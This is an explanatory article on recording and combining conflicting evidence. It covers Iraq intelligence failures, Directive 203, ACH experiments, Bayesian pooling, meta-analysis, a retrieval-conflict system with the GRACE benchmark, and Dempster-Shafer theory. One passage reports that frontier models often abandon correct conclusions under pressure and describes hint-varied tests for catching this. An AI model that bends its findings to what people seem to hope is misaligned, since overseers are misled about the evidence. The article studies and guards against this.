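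After the invasion, US-led inspectors found neither stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons nor a revived nuclear programme, and concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2004 that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. It also found that the agencies had not used devil's advocacy or similar methods to challenge their assumptions. A presidential commission in 2005 called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It also criticised the president's daily briefings for repeating the same material, which made a few sources look like many.

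The Iraq case does not show that dissenters are usually right. Energy was right about the tubes but wrong about the nuclear programme, and State did not dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Part of the case for biological weapons came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his claims. A dissent note can record only doubts that somebody has, so it does not help when every source makes the same mistake.

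When an AI system shortens a report, it should still avoid using "some" as the white paper does. If Lab B and a hospital found no contamination and Lab A found it, "Most tests were clean, though some differed" would be accurate. But it would be a poor summary if Lab A was the only laboratory equipped to detect that kind of contamination. The system should attach the objection to the claim it disputes, include the dissenter's name and main reason, and keep all of this in every shorter version.

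### What Directive 203 requires

The main US rules on recording disagreement are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standards that ODNI first issued in 2007. ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards* dates the latest revision to June 2023. The technical amendments since 2015 deal with training and the office that hears complaints, and do not change the rules on alternatives and dissent.

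Four of the rules bear directly on conflicting sources:

- **Likelihood and confidence.** Reports "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence. A reader could take "We have low confidence that contamination is likely" to mean that contamination is unlikely.
- **Alternatives.** Analysts should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", particularly when uncertainty is high or when an improbable event would have serious results. They should also name indicators that would make each alternative more or less likely.
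- **Contrary information.** Reports should acknowledge "significant supporting and contrary information affecting judgments". This applies even if all the agencies agree, because the evidence may still point both ways.
- **Differences between agencies.** Significant differences in judgment should be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", who are the officials that use the report.

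The directive also requires analysts to put a clear main message up front and not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, so they must still give an answer when they record dissent. They should also state any assumption that is critical to a judgment and explain what would follow if that assumption were wrong.

For the first batch, a report in this style might begin: "The chance of contamination is roughly even. Our confidence in this judgment is low because two equally trusted labs reached opposite results. Lab B disputes the judgment because it found no contamination in its vials." The writer could add that retesting Lab A's remaining vials would probably show which explanation is right.

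Under the directive, differences should reach the customer, but it doesn't specify where in the report they belong or whether shorter versions must include them. An annex 60 pages from the disputed claim might satisfy it. A builder who adopts these rules for an AI system should add one about placement.

Analysts can also complain if they believe a report lacks objectivity or was influenced by politics. They normally have to complain to their own agency first, but they can go to ODNI's ombudsman if that fails or if they fear the agency won't keep the complaint confidential. Lab B would need a similar way to complain if the manufacturer's system kept leaving out its results, since the overseer would not know that anything was missing.

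### Experiments on ACH

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half of the analysts to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it. The others received no training until afterwards and could work however they liked.

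Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts were told each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The researchers assumed that the features were unrelated and calculated that the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the most likely tribe and a 31% chance for the next.

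| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 features as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive their conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
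| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Training in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate. One likely reason is that ACH has no step for prior information, such as a tribe's share of the population. The ACH group was also much more likely to rank hypotheses as tied, partly because the method reduces exact percentages to a few coarse marks. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed its rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most counted evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better approach.

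The same analysts also estimated the probability of each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Both differences could be due to chance, since the groups were small. The ACH group was far better at judging which features were useful, but within that group, the analysts who judged this well did not estimate the probabilities more accurately than the rest. Rescaling each analyst's figures to add up to 100% reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 13.

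Karvetski and Mandel tried to make this unusually tidy task more realistic. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely" and included reports from informants of varying reliability. Participants had first said what probability they took each of these terms to mean, so the researchers could check whether each person's conclusions were consistent with that person's own reading of the evidence. Participants who used ACH did no better than those who used no technique.

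Other results are mixed but give ACH little support. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Artner and colleagues describe two older experiments with military analysts. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In another experiment, with just 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those without a background in intelligence. Mandel co-wrote most of the recent studies critical of ACH, so they are not fully independent of one another.

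### The case for keeping the techniques

Defenders of the techniques mostly argue that they make reasoning visible. Heuer promised that ACH would lead analysts through a sensible process and leave a record, but not that it would produce the right answer. In a small sample of US intelligence publications, Artner and colleagues found that those using structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. The reasoning behind the techniques wasn't always clear to the reader, though, and the broader coverage may have arisen because better analysts were more willing to use them. Many analysts complained that the techniques take too long, but supporters reply that they save time later in editing and coordination.

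Another fair objection is that the UK experiment gave participants the hypotheses and all the evidence, when finding them is much of an analyst's work. Dhami and colleagues respond that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. This is a good argument about weighing evidence, but not about coming up with new explanations, because the experiment hardly tested that.

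Someone reporting disagreement has more need to know whether a matrix helps two people find out why they disagree. Dhami and colleagues note that there is little evidence either way. In the one group study they describe, all nine teams of three students used ACH, so it cannot be used to compare teams with and without the method. The experiments are therefore a strong reason not to use ACH totals to choose an answer, but a much weaker reason not to use the matrix as a record.

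### Language models as analysts

Researchers have begun to build these techniques into tools based on language models. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool for comparing judgments. In its intelligence example, an analyst writes two competing five-year forecasts, and the tool helps evaluate both against a collection of documents. It displays each argument's parts and how they relate, so the analyst can see which claims support or oppose a forecast. The researchers evaluated the tool with worked examples and expert feedback, which can show whether analysts would find it useful but not whether it would make their forecasts more accurate.

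*Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, gives the model more of the work. Its methods include an ACH procedure, in which the model scores each item of evidence against several hypotheses, and a check that identifies and tests hidden assumptions. Another method has the model build its hypotheses from the most diagnostic evidence. The evaluation compares complete sets of hypotheses, so it suits the first step of ACH, which is generating them. A builder would still need to test whether the model scores the evidence correctly.

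A program can avoid some of the UK analysts' mistakes. It can apply one scoring rule to every item, which only one of the 25 analysts in the ACH group did, and it need not leave out the population figures. But its marks may depend on the wording of the request. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested whether 14 frontier models reached correct conclusions from data and kept to them under pressure to conclude something else. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions under pressure.

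A builder who chooses a model for its benchmark scores could therefore end up with one that reports the batch as clean whenever the manufacturer seems to hope it is. As a precaution, the builder can have the model fill in the matrix three times: once with neutral instructions, once with a hint that the batch is clean and once with a hint that it is contaminated. Any mark that changes depends on the hint as well as the evidence, so a person should check it. The builder can also vary the order of the evidence, because document order strongly affected the models that Han and colleagues tested.

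Heuer suggested a refinement that is more practical for a computer than for a busy analyst. Each cell can hold the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, instead of a mark for consistent or inconsistent. Lab B's successful check might then get 0.02 under "assay failed", while the shared carton gets 0.4 under "patchy contamination". The two no longer count as equal objections, and the manufacturer can use Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with what it already knows about how often its batches are contaminated.

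## Combining sources with Bayesian methods

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The overseer starts with the odds of contamination before any test and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the batch is contaminated, divided by its probability if the batch is clean. If one batch in ten is contaminated, the starting odds are 1 to 9. A test result that is 18 times as probable if the batch is contaminated as if it is clean raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

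"Likelihood" here means, as in statistics, how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, whereas analysts use the word in their reports to mean how probable the claim is.

The two labs reported probabilities of contamination, not likelihood ratios, so the system needs a formula that combines probabilities. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed the formulas statisticians had proposed, and three of them are still the usual choices.

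### Three formulas

If the overseer trusts the labs equally and starts from a probability of 0.5, all three formulas give 0.5 for the original figures of 0.9 and 0.1, because both are equally far from 0.5. The results differ if Lab B reports 0.2 instead.

| Method | Formula | Result for 0.9 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ | 0.55 |
| Logarithmic pool | odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ | √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, or 0.60 |
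| Multiplication | odds = o₁ × o₂ / o₀ | 9 × 0.25 / 1 = 2.25, or 0.69 |

Here p₁ and p₂ are the labs' probabilities, o₁ and o₂ are those probabilities converted to odds, and o₀ is the prior odds (the odds before either lab's test). The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and are both 0.5 in this example.

A reader can't tell from any of these results that the labs disagreed. Two labs that both reported 0.55 would produce the same linear pool, and two labs that both reported 0.6 would produce the same logarithmic pool (0.60) and the same probability after multiplication (0.69).

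The linear pool is a weighted average of the sources' probabilities. Its main attraction, according to Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), is that the result for each claim depends only on the sources' probabilities for that claim, so nobody can change it by adding other questions to the list. However, the result can depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose an inspector finds a cracked seal, which is twice as common on contaminated batches. If both labs update first, their probabilities of contamination become 95% and 33%, which average to 64%. If the system averages first and then updates, it gets 71%. Somebody who controls when the labs learn about the seal can therefore move the estimate by seven points.

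The logarithmic pool gives 75% either way. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) that, under certain technical conditions, this pool is the only formula for which the order never matters.

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) doubt that the order of averaging and updating should be irrelevant. In their example, Daniel thinks a horse probably won yesterday's race and Fang thinks it probably lost. After they both read that it won, Daniel has the better record and arguably deserves more weight. Averaging before updating gives him that extra weight. In the vaccine example, Lab A's figure made a cracked seal more probable than Lab B's did, and the 71% result is the same as if Lab A's weight had risen from 50% to 61%.

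Another weakness of the logarithmic pool is that its result depends on how finely the system divides the possible answers. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with weather forecasts. The same problem arises if both labs think there is a 50% chance that the batch is clean, but Lab A gives one bacterium 49% and another 1%, and Lab B gives the reverse. If the system pools only "clean" and "contaminated", it gets 50% for clean. If it pools all three possibilities, it gets 78%. The labs' disagreement about which bacterium is present has made the batch look safer than either lab thinks it is.

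*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that no formula can avoid both problems unless it copies one source. The paper also cites Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, who replied that a pooled probability is not any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. That is a fair defence of the formulas, but it is also a reason not to present the pooled probability as the system's considered judgment.

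### What the sources knew

According to Dietrich and List, the choice of formula depends mainly on whether the sources had the same information. If two labs interpret the same test data and both arrive at 0.9, the combined probability should be 0.9, and the logarithmic pool gives that result. If they ran separate tests, each result supports the other, so the combined probability should be higher; with a prior probability of 0.5, multiplication gives 0.99.

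In Friedman and Zeckhauser's example, two analysts start from a 5% chance of an attack and separately raise it to 30% and 40%. The average is 35%, but if their discoveries are independent evidence, multiplying the prior odds by both likelihood ratios gives the correct figure of 84%.

Combining two sources' reports by multiplication requires that, once we know whether the claim is true, one report gives no further information about the other. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derive a product formula under this assumption. If the sources share errors, multiplication counts the same evidence twice and makes the result too extreme.

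Multiplication also requires the prior, which can change what a report means. Suppose 10% of batches are contaminated and both labs took this into account. Lab B's figure of 0.1 is then just the usual rate, so its test provided no evidence either way, and the combined probability is Lab A's 0.9. If both labs instead started from 0.5, Lab B's evidence against contamination is as strong as Lab A's evidence for it, and the combined probability is 0.5. A system that has only the two figures can't tell whether Lab B found evidence against contamination or no evidence, so it should ask each source for its starting probability or, better, its likelihood ratio.

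Dietrich and List conclude, a little too harshly, that the linear pool can be a fair way to represent a group but not a good way to combine its evidence. Genest and Schervish show that an average can follow from Bayes' theorem when it includes the decision maker's own prior and she has specified only the average report she expects from each source. An overseer who knows very little about her sources may be close to that position.

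Practical results don't settle which pooling method is better. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic pool typically beats the linear pool on real data. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* reports that the linear pool is the most widely used method and often outperforms more sophisticated ones, which tend to fit past data too closely. These findings are compatible because an equally weighted logarithmic pool is hardly more sophisticated than an average.

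The logarithmic pool probably succeeds because it gives more weight to very low probabilities than the linear pool does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a monster under one of three beds, where each of two experts has almost ruled out a different bed. The linear pool gives the third bed about 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, which is much more sensible. But this also gives an overconfident source a near veto. If Lab B reports 0.001 instead of 0.1, the linear pool falls only from 50% to 45%, but the logarithmic pool falls to 9%. If Lab B reports exactly zero, the logarithmic pool falls to zero, however many other labs disagree. A builder whose sources include language models should therefore limit how extreme a stated probability can be.

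### Combining measurements

A conflict between measurements can disappear even more completely. Suppose the safe limit for a toxin is 18 units per dose, and Lab A finds 10 units while Lab B finds 20. Each measurement has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1 unit.

Precision weighting gives each measurement a weight of 1/s², where s is its standard error. The combined estimate is the weighted average, and its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight. If Lab A measures 10 and Lab B measures 20, each with a standard error of 1, the combined estimate is 15 with a standard error of 1/√2, or 0.71. Its 95% interval, 13.6 to 16.4, does not overlap Lab A's (8 to 12) or Lab B's (18 to 22).

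Taken at face value, this estimate implies a chance of about 1 in 90,000 that the toxin exceeds the limit, although Lab B's measurement alone would put the chance at 98%. The formula for the standard error uses only the labs' standard errors, not their measurements, so the report would be identical if both labs had found 15.

A random-effects model allows for real differences between the labs' results, beyond random error. It estimates the variance of those differences, τ². Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, give this formula for two results, y₁ and y₂:

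τ² = ((y₁ − y₂)² − s₁² − s₂²) / 2

For the two labs, τ² is (100 − 1 − 1) / 2, or 49. Each measurement now has a weight of 1/(s² + τ²), or 1/50. The estimate is still 15, but its standard error is 5, and the chance that the average level exceeds the limit rises to 27%.

The model also gives a measure of heterogeneity, I², which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between the labs. Here it is τ²/(s² + τ²), or 98%. This is a clear warning, but I² is only a relative measure, as *Likelihood-based meta-analysis with few studies* (2018) stresses. If the labs' instruments were less precise, with standard errors of 7, the same τ² would give an I² of 50%. A system should therefore report the two measurements alongside I².

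Two results are also too few for a reliable estimate of τ². In simulations by Friede and colleagues, the formula often gave zero even when the studies truly differed by a large amount, including 29% of the time with two small studies. It also gave zero in four of their five real examples, all pairs of rare-disease trials. The error can also go the other way. *Estimates of heterogeneity (I2) can be biased in small meta-analyses* (2014) calculates that seven studies with no real differences would have an average I² of about 12%.

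One standard correction for having so few studies multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. The resulting interval for the two labs runs from −49 to 79 units, which is useless because a dose can't contain a negative amount of toxin. Friede and colleagues recommend giving the model a prior for how much studies of this kind usually differ. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were narrow enough to use and generally contained the true value if the real differences were within the range the prior allowed for.

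### When the answer has two peaks

Even with a wider interval, the most probable value is still 15, which neither lab found. This happens because both methods assume normal errors, which follow a bell curve and are almost never very large. If the true value is 15, both labs are wrong by 5 standard errors. If it is 10, Lab A is exactly right and Lab B is wrong by 10 standard errors. With normal errors and a standard error of 1, the first explanation is about 70 billion times as probable as the second.

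Heavy-tailed distributions allow for an occasional huge error, so under them a wide disagreement between two labs is more likely to come from one large error than from two moderate ones. For example, suppose the labs measure 10 and 20, and both labs' errors follow a Cauchy distribution with a width of 1. The probability curve for the true value then has peaks at 10.1 and 19.9, each nearly seven times as high as the dip at 15. The curve has two peaks only when the measurements are more than two widths apart, so measurements that nearly agree still produce a single peak.

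If Lab B's errors are heavy-tailed and Lab A's are normal, there is a single peak at 10.2, and Lab B's measurement has almost no effect. This choice of error distributions settles the dispute in Lab A's favour, which is reasonable if Lab B is known for occasional blunders. But the overseer would probably not recognise a setting in the statistical model as a judgment about who is right.

O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review the theory behind these effects in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They warn that the known results do not extend to models as complex as those people routinely use, so a builder can't assume that adding heavy tails to a complex model will preserve a conflict. Even when it does, reporting only the average would hide the conflict, because the average of the curve with two peaks is 15 again. The system should therefore report both peaks.

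### Modelling how a lab can fail

A heavy-tailed model allows for a large error without representing its cause. An overseer who wants to know whether a lab has failed needs a model that includes the lab's failure as a possibility. Dietrich and List describe the general approach, called supra-Bayesian pooling, which is to treat the sources' reports as evidence and work out how probable those reports would be in each possible situation.

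Suppose the labs report each batch as "contaminated" or "clean", and half of all batches are contaminated. Each lab has a 0.8 probability of being sound. A sound lab is right 90% of the time, and an unsound lab just guesses. The labs fail independently, and on this batch they disagree.

1. The probability that a lab's verdict is right is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82.
2. The labs contradict each other if exactly one is right, which has a probability of 2 × 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.295.
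3. The probability that both are sound and still contradict each other is 0.8² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.115.
4. Given the contradiction, the probability that both are sound is 0.115 / 0.295, or 0.39. The probability that at least one is unsound is therefore 0.61.

Before the verdicts, the probability that at least one lab was unsound was 0.36. If the labs had agreed, it would have fallen to 0.26. The probability of contamination is 0.5 both before and after the contradictory verdicts, so the overseer can learn nothing about the batch from the conflict, but she can learn a lot about the labs. Bayesian methods don't have to hide this from her, but a system does if it calculates all these probabilities and reports only the 0.5.

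The model can also help her decide what to do next. Each lab's probability of being unsound has risen from 0.2 to 0.34, so she has no reason to suspect one more than the other. But suppose Lab A reported contamination and she can find out for certain whether Lab B is sound. The probability of contamination rises to 82% if Lab B is unsound and falls to 34% if it is sound. Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted analysts to state this responsiveness, and here the system can do so automatically.

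The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If sound labs are right 99% of the time instead of 90%, the probability that at least one lab is unsound after a contradiction is 0.93. If instead each lab has a 95% chance of being sound and the other original figures stay the same, that probability is only 0.23, and the most likely explanation is that a sound lab made an ordinary mistake. Dietrich and List object that it is unclear where the numbers for such a detailed model would come from. A manufacturer that has used both labs for years may be able to estimate them from past verdicts on batches whose condition later became clear, but a search system has no such record for a website that is new to it.

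### Documents against the model's memory

Most methods for handling conflicts between a retrieved document and a language model's own knowledge follow a fixed rule, such as trusting the document. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran show that any such rule will do badly in some cases.

They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If a share π of the documents is right, a fixed rule's expected score is:

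π × (its score on right documents) + (1 − π) × (its score on wrong documents)

A fixed rule's average score, plotted against the share of documents that are right (π), is a straight line. AdaCAD, which favours documents that change the model's predictions, averages 66.8 points per hundred questions with right documents and −61.5 with wrong ones. The same small model with an ordinary prompt averages 55.7 and −19.1, so AdaCAD is the better choice only if more than about 79% of the documents are right. A system that knows π can choose the best rule for each value of π, so no fixed rule's line can rise above the curve of its best possible scores.

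AdaCAD adapts to each question by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the gap between the model's predictions with and without the document. This measure is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of predictions doesn't change it. It can therefore show that the sources conflict but not which is right. By Bayes' rule, a system can learn which is right only from a prior or from evidence that would be more probable if one source were right than if the other were.

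Ignoring this led to many more wrong answers. Pham and Tran gave the model a wrong document for each of 267 questions that it could answer correctly on its own. With the ordinary prompt, it declined to answer 68.2% of them and got 19.9% wrong. With AdaCAD, it got 69.7% wrong.

### An answer in two voices

Pham and Tran's system separately collects evidence about the model's knowledge. It prompts the model six times to write short notes of relevant facts. A fact the model has learned tends to appear every time, while a guess may appear only once. In one example, the model correctly named the biologist Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser in all six runs, but a false name for the adviser's own adviser appeared in only one. A small network uses how often a fact appears, along with other signals, to estimate how likely each note is to be true.

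The language model then receives the question, the document and the notes, and writes a two-part answer of the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." It also records whether the two parts agree, complement each other or conflict.

When the task allows only one answer, another small model, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate is right. The user can adjust for how reliable the documents are by stating π. The designers trained the selector on data in which a quarter of the documents were right, so for a candidate that comes from the document, it calculates:

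new odds = old odds × (π / (1 − π)) / (0.25 / 0.75)

Suppose the system assigns the document's answer a 40% probability. If the user says that half of the documents are right, the probability rises to 67%. If the user says that one in ten is right, it falls to 18%. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above 50%, and otherwise declines to answer.

### What GRACE measures

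To test the system, Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE, which keeps each question the same and changes only the facts supplied with it, so any change in the score must come from those facts. The questions come from an existing dataset, LC-QuAD 2.0, and the facts from Wikidata. Each question has four sets of facts: one with the right facts, one missing a necessary fact, one with a wrong fact in its place, and one with both the right and wrong facts.

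The table shows the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 675 questions. USC chooses the most consistent of several sampled answers, and Astute RAG relies more on the model's memory.

| Method | Right facts | Fact missing | Wrong fact | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| USC | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
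| Astute RAG | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| Pham and Tran's system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |

The system's lead over USC comes entirely from the version with a wrong fact, and it scores slightly lower on the other three. With the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 35.0, against 27.5 for the best alternative.

Pham and Tran also mixed the correct and incorrect versions in different proportions and told the system the true proportion. With Qwen, the system beat the best alternative by 21 to 26 points when at most half of the contexts were right. The lead shrank to 11 points at 75% and to an insignificant 1.5 at 99%, so a company whose documents are nearly always right would gain almost nothing from using the system.

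### Where the method fails

The system depends on the model having some useful knowledge. On a set of yes/no questions about housing law, Qwen alone was wrong 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt, because most of the evidence the notes added was bad.

The selector also did not transfer well to new material. On ClashEval, a test in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the Llama version gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. It still beat most of the alternatives, but its score of −29.1 was worse than the −9.5 of a method that ignored the documents and declined most questions. These results are a better guide to performance elsewhere than those on GRACE, which Pham and Tran used to develop the system.

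GRACE scores only the final answer, so it doesn't test whether people make better decisions when they see both voices. The selector's single answer hides the conflict, so a system with an overseer should keep the answer in two voices and state the value of π it used.

That value is the hardest to obtain. The mixture tests supplied the true proportion, but a real system has to estimate it, perhaps by checking a sample of past documents, and the estimate may not hold for a new topic. Without a good estimate, the system can report the value at which its answer would change. In the example above, where the selector starts at 40%, the document's answer becomes more than 50% likely when π is above one third. The overseer may well know whether more than a third of such documents are right, even if she doesn't know exactly how reliable they are.

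## Combining sources with evidence theory

Bayesian methods need a probability from every source, even one that has no evidence on the question. Evidence theory allows belief to remain uncommitted for such a source.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The method starts with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. For a vaccine batch, they might be "clean", "contaminated with bacterium X" and "contaminated with bacterium Y". A mass function divides a total of 1 among sets of these answers. Mass on a single answer represents evidence for that answer, while mass on a larger set represents evidence that the true answer is in the set, without indicating which one it is. Mass on the set of all the answers represents ignorance.

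Suppose a lab's test is good at detecting contamination but poor at identifying the bacterium. The lab might assign a mass of 0.2 to bacterium X, 0.5 to "X or Y" and 0.1 to "clean", and leave 0.2 uncommitted, on "X, Y or clean". *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) defines two quantities, belief and plausibility. Belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that lie entirely within it, so belief in contamination is 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7. Plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap the claim, which includes the uncommitted 0.2, so the plausibility of contamination is 0.9. For bacterium Y alone, belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.7, because no mass is on Y specifically and only 0.3 is on sets that exclude it.

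Sentz and Ferson give the example of an expert who thinks there is a 0.3 chance that component A caused a system failure and knows nothing about components B and C. A conventional analysis would split the remaining 0.7 equally, giving B and C each a precise probability of 0.35 that the expert's knowledge doesn't support. With a mass function, the expert can put the 0.7 on "B or C" without dividing it. If the 0.3 reflects weak evidence for A and no evidence against it, the expert can put the 0.7 on "A, B or C" instead.

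Subjective logic expresses the same idea in a form that suits neural networks. An opinion gives each answer a belief mass b and a base rate a, the answer's probability before any evidence. It also has an uncertainty mass u for what the evidence leaves open. The probability of an answer is b + u × a. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (Usama and Jung, 2026) uses such opinions to combine signals such as a speaker's voice, face and words. The masses come from scores for the amount of evidence. If there are M possible answers and E units of evidence in total, an answer with e units gets a belief mass of e / (E + M), and u is M / (E + M).

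A lab with a spoiled sample has no evidence, so its uncertainty, u, is 1. A lab with 24 units of evidence for contamination and 24 against has belief masses of 0.48 and 0.48 and a u of 0.04. With a base rate of 0.5, both labs give a 50% probability of contamination, but their values of u differ. However, u doesn't show whether labs conflict. If Lab A has 45 units for contamination and 3 against, and Lab B has the reverse, a system that adds up the units gets 48 on each side and a u of 0.02, which makes the 50% probability look well founded even though the labs disagree.

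### Dempster's rule

The original method for combining two mass functions is Dempster's rule, which has four steps:

1. Multiply each mass from one source by each mass from the other.
2. If the two sets overlap, give the product to the overlap.
3. If they don't overlap, add the product to the conflict mass, K.
4. Discard K and divide everything else by 1 − K, so that the masses add up to 1 again.

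If two labs each put 0.8 on "contaminated" and leave 0.2 uncommitted, combining their reports leaves 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 uncommitted and puts a mass of 0.96 on contamination. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, notes that Bishop George Hooper's seventeenth-century rule for agreeing witnesses is a simple case of this way of combining evidence.

The rule assumes that the sources are independent. If eight web pages copy one weak result and each page counts as 0.35 for contamination, the uncommitted mass falls to 0.65 to the eighth power, or about 0.03. The system then has 97% belief in a claim supported by one weak test. Early critics complained that evidence theory, unlike Bayesian theory, has no definition of independence. Shafer replies that under either theory somebody has to judge whether the evidence is independent, and the mathematics cannot make that judgment.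 He is right, so evidence theory needs the same checks on copying and shared errors as any other method.

In the two-lab case, the conflicting mass K is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. "Contaminated" and "clean" each have a mass of 0.09, and dividing by the remaining 0.18 again gives 50% for each. K is lost unless the system saves it.

### Zadeh's two doctors

In a 1984 review of Shafer's book on the theory, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described two doctors who examine the same patient. The first gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The conflict mass is

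K = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999

The only product outside the conflict is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, for a tumour. Dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so under the rule a tumour is certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Ordinary probability gives the same answer. With a uniform prior, multiplying the doctors' probabilities gives 0.99 × 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 for concussion and 0.0001 for a tumour, so the tumour is the only possibility left. The logarithmic pool also makes the tumour certain, while averaging the probabilities gives it 1%.

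The problem comes from the zeros. The first doctor has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so the combined probability of a tumour would be 100% whether each doctor gave it 0.01 or 0.5. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) makes a similar point about a generalised version of the example, where the result can be independent of the numbers the sources supply. *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions* (Dubois and Prade, 1985) showed that a zero and a very small value can lead to very different results. If each doctor moves 0.001 of probability from their preferred diagnosis to the other doctor's, the probability of a tumour falls from 100% to about 5%.

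A zero can also remove a source's influence completely. Suppose Lab A puts 0.7 on bacterium X, 0.3 on "X or Y" and nothing on "clean", while Lab B puts 0.9 on "clean" and 0.1 on "X or Y". Dempster's rule returns exactly Lab A's masses, as if Lab B had never reported, and K is 0.9. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* calls this kind of result dictatorial. Limiting how extreme a source's figures can be, as with the logarithmic pool, would prevent much of it.

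### The defence of Dempster's rule

Defenders reply that the tumour is the right diagnosis if both doctors are completely reliable, because one has excluded concussion, the other has excluded meningitis, and the patient must have one of the three conditions. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) attributes the strange result to applying the rule when its assumption of full reliability is false. The same arithmetic gives a sensible result for two friends choosing among three films. If each has a favourite that the other refuses to see, they will watch the third film, however little either likes it.

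When sources may be wrong, Shafer proposed discounting them before combining them. The system multiplies a source's masses by the degree of trust in it and moves the rest to the set of all answers. Discounting each doctor by just 1% removes the paradox, because Dempster's rule then gives 49% to meningitis, 49% to concussion and 1.5% to a tumour, and leaves 0.5% uncommitted.

*Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, a worked example for a statistics package, credits Rolf Haenni with explaining the surprising result in 2005. He argued that the fault lies in the model of the doctors, not in the rule. *Zadeh Example*, from the same package, gives plausibilities of 0.99 for meningitis, 0.99 for concussion and 0.019 for a tumour. Those figures also follow from assuming only that at least one doctor is right.

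*DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original one open. That is true, but the modification is his point, since few people would object to the original result if they knew that neither doctor could be wrong. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* makes a better objection, arguing that nobody should use discounting as a patch after seeing a bad result, and that it doesn't solve the underlying problem when the conflict remains high. With 90% trust in each doctor, K is still 0.81, and Dempster's rule still discards that conflict, so discounting corrects the diagnosis without showing the reader that the doctors contradicted each other.

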